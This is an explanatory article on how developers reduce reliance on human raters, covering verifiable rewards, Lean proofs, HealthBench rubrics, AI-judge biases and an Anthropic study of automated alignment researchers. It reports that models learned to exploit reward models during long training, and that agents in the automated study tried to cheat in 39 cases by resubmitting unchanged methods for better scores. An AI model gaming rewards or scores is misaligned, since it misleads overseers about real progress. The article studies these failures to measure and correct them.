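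DeepSeek first made an experimental version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with no demonstrations. The model had to give its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format so that software could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, software ran tests on the model's code. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model for R1-Zero because long training tends to exploit such a model's mistakes.

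The model answered each question 16 times, and the training algorithm compared each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose correct answers earn 1 point, wrong ones earn 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has only about a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The method therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and that ability comes from pretraining on human writing.

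R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, without any rater judging its reasoning. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, since the checks did little to reward clear writing.

To make the released version, R1, DeepSeek brought some human judgement back. Annotators rewrote examples of the model's reasoning in a more natural style and checked further examples that a model had rewritten. DeepSeek also added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The comparisons for the helpfulness reward model came from another DeepSeek model. The company used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that the model could learn to exploit them if training with them went on longer.

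Software can't check most advice against a known answer. Someone who quits their job to sell candles on a chatbot's advice may not know for years whether it was a good idea, and even then the result may depend more on the price of wax than on the advice. An automatic test could check a profit forecast for arithmetic errors, but it couldn't determine how much risk the person should accept. Code can be checked only in part. Tests can show that a program gives the right output for certain inputs, but not whether another programmer could maintain it. Someone also has to write the tests, or at least check that they test the right thing.

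Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of a task that needs no rater. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows, so a persuasive tone or extra length doesn't help. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public, many of them with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the company warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

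Even with a checked proof, mathematicians must make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. Someone who forgets this might prove a different theorem from the one they wanted. Mathematicians also decide which theorems are worth proving.

### Rubrics and HealthBench

For tasks without a single right answer, developers can break the judgement into smaller questions with a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a person or a model scores an answer. In 2025, OpenAI published one of the largest collections of rubrics as part of HealthBench, a test of how well chatbots handle conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), the test has 5,000 conversations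 with a median of 11 criteria each, and models generated most of the conversations.

Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 6 for suggesting a home remedy. An answer that suggests both the ambulance and the remedy gets 4 of the 15 available points, or 27 percent. A model, GPT-4.1 in the original test, checks the answer against each criterion. Because the doctors don't have to read the answers, a developer can score thousands overnight.

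Choosing the scoring rule takes judgement too. In HealthBench, points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test with 30 criteria for each case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten.

Rubrics can also provide rewards for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with this method than with an AI judge that gives each answer a single overall score. A reward based on "tells the user to call an ambulance" is harder to earn with a confident style than one based on "is helpful".

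### How well does the automatic grader agree with doctors?

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to getting "met" and "not met" right. The equal weighting matters because physicians chose "met" 77 percent of the time. A grader that always chose "met" would be right that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.43.

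*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between two doctors ranges from 55 to 75 percent, as does agreement between a doctor and the grader. The grader was therefore about as good as a second doctor at predicting the first one's decision. But the comparison used only 34 general criteria that several doctors had approved, so it is weaker evidence of how well the grader applies the tens of thousands of criteria that individual doctors wrote for particular conversations.

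A later check was slightly less favourable. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, tried several graders on 52 of the original English cases. They scored between 0.667 and 0.674, compared with 0.728 for agreement among the doctors. The researchers call this check indirect, and the sample is small.

Disagreement among doctors limits how often any grader can match them. In the Japanese test, two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of items. If every item had a right answer and the doctors made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be right about 86 percent of the time. A perfect grader would then match a given doctor only about 86 percent of the time, and a developer who looked only at that figure might wrongly conclude that the grader needed fixing.

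Borgohain and Mariathas studied why doctors disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases in HealthBench. Differences in how strict the doctors were explained little of the variation in their decisions. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Filling in the missing information might help, though it would remove only a small part of the disagreement. Most of it depended on the particular case in ways the researchers couldn't predict.

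OpenAI has since turned to doctors again for a harder test, HealthBench Professional, which is based on clinicians' own chats. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

### Biases of AI judges

AI judges have biases that researchers can measure by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) swapped the order of two answers and asked for a second verdict. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, and an early version of Claude in 24 percent. Developers can reduce this bias by asking in both orders and averaging the results.

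Length also has a large effect on an AI judge's choices. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) compared one GPT-4 model's normal answers with answers it gave when told to be brief or detailed. The judge preferred the brief answers to the normal ones 22.9 percent of the time, and the detailed answers to the normal ones 64.3 percent of the time.

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided better evidence. When models were trained to recognise their own writing, those that got better at it also favoured their own writing more strongly. All these judges are old now, and newer ones may do better, but researchers still take precautions. When the main grader comes from the same company as a model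 being tested, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that model's rank under a second grader.

Only some of these biases look like copies of human ones. Raters often prefer longer answers too, so a model trained on their choices could have learned to do the same. A model's preference for its own writing is harder to explain that way, because raters don't usually know which model wrote an answer. A judge can also have preferences left over from pretraining, as with the reward models that scored "Love" or "Freedom" highest.

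In a test with chatbot conversations, GPT-4's judgements agreed with people's more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That may be enough for a company that wants to know which tone its users like. Agreement is less helpful when the people are wrong. If raters preferred a made-up plot to an honest "I'm not sure", a model that learned from them may make the same choice.

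An AI judge's errors are also less likely than human raters' errors to cancel out. A majority vote corrects many of the raters' mistakes if those mistakes are independent, but asking one model the same question 101 times adds very little if it makes the same mistake every time. Using models from several companies should help, but perhaps not by much if the models learned from similar text and from each other's answers.

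### Automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which models did much of the work of designing the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and failing to admit uncertainty.

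Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code for it. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the fault. The agents could see each other's results before trying again.

The score on each test was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. The researchers combined the three scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the cube root. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and nothing on the third would score zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. This made it hard to succeed by training for only one test.

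The agents couldn't use Claude or any larger model to write the training data. Most of their methods used the small model's own answers instead. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the model on answers in which it had not given in to the user. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault.

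For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

The agents had an advantage. They tested roughly 150 methods for each fault, while the people submitted one version of an idea and never saw how it performed. Luck also raises the highest of 150 scores. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison. Anthropic's most striking figures also need careful reading. On deception, agents closed 85 percent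 of the gap and people closed 20 percent, but the figure for people is an average across six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

The researchers found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap on a simulated audit, almost as much as the 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. But the early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and the audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

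These experiments needed no raters to compare answers, but they relied heavily on people's earlier decisions about what counts as sycophancy or deception and how to test for it. The researchers say their results may not extend to problems without good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that if a task is hard to check, automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then wrongly believe it had solved the problem, which would be worse than slow progress.

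### What companies still pay people to do

Companies still appear to be spending heavily on human feedback, which suggests that models and tests have not made it unnecessary. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had earned more than $1 billion in revenue the year before. In October 2025, when investors valued Mercor at $10 billion, TechCrunch reported that the company was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Mercor put its average pay at about $85 an hour at the time, so that sum would buy nearly 18,000 hours of work a day.

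CBS News found AI companies advertising for litigators, air traffic controllers, musicians and improv actors. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company hires everyone from chess champions to wine hobbyists. Mike Prokop, an anaesthetist who has worked with Mercor, said experts like him are teaching models the deeper reasoning they still lack. Foody expects training AI agents to become the largest job category in the world, but his company sells this labour.

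Developers spend so much on human data that they probably don't think they can manage without people yet. But high spending doesn't prove that the work is necessary. A company might pay for expert data because it improves a model slightly and costs little compared with computer chips. The totals also combine spending on people who compare answers with spending on people who write tasks and criteria, so they don't show how much one kind of work is replacing the other.

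### Which tasks no longer need raters

Nelson's prediction was wrong for several kinds of task. Developers don't need raters to judge a mathematics answer when the solution is known, or a proof when Lean can check it. The same is true of much programming, if the tests are good. Models can also do a lot of the routine comparing that raters did in 2022, especially when a company can write down what it wants and only needs those instructions applied.

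The claim that chatbots depend on human feedback holds up better where people disagree about what a good answer is, or where nobody can check it quickly. A model can compare a thousand replies to the candle seller, but its choices are only as good as the standard it applies, and a company can test that standard only by asking people or seeing what happens to them. In medicine, doctors still have to write and revise the criteria, even if they no longer grade each answer. Someone also has to notice a new kind of failure before anyone can write a test for it.

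Replacing raters with written rules gives the people who write the rules more influence over a chatbot. A careless rater spoils a few hundred comparisons among many thousands, and other raters may outvote them. But a doctor who writes a bad criterion, or an employee who words a principle badly, affects every answer that the grader scores with it. HealthBench averages about 185 criteria per physician, and one person wrote most of Claude's constitution. Companies that need fewer raters therefore have more reason to check the rule writers' work and to let outsiders examine it.
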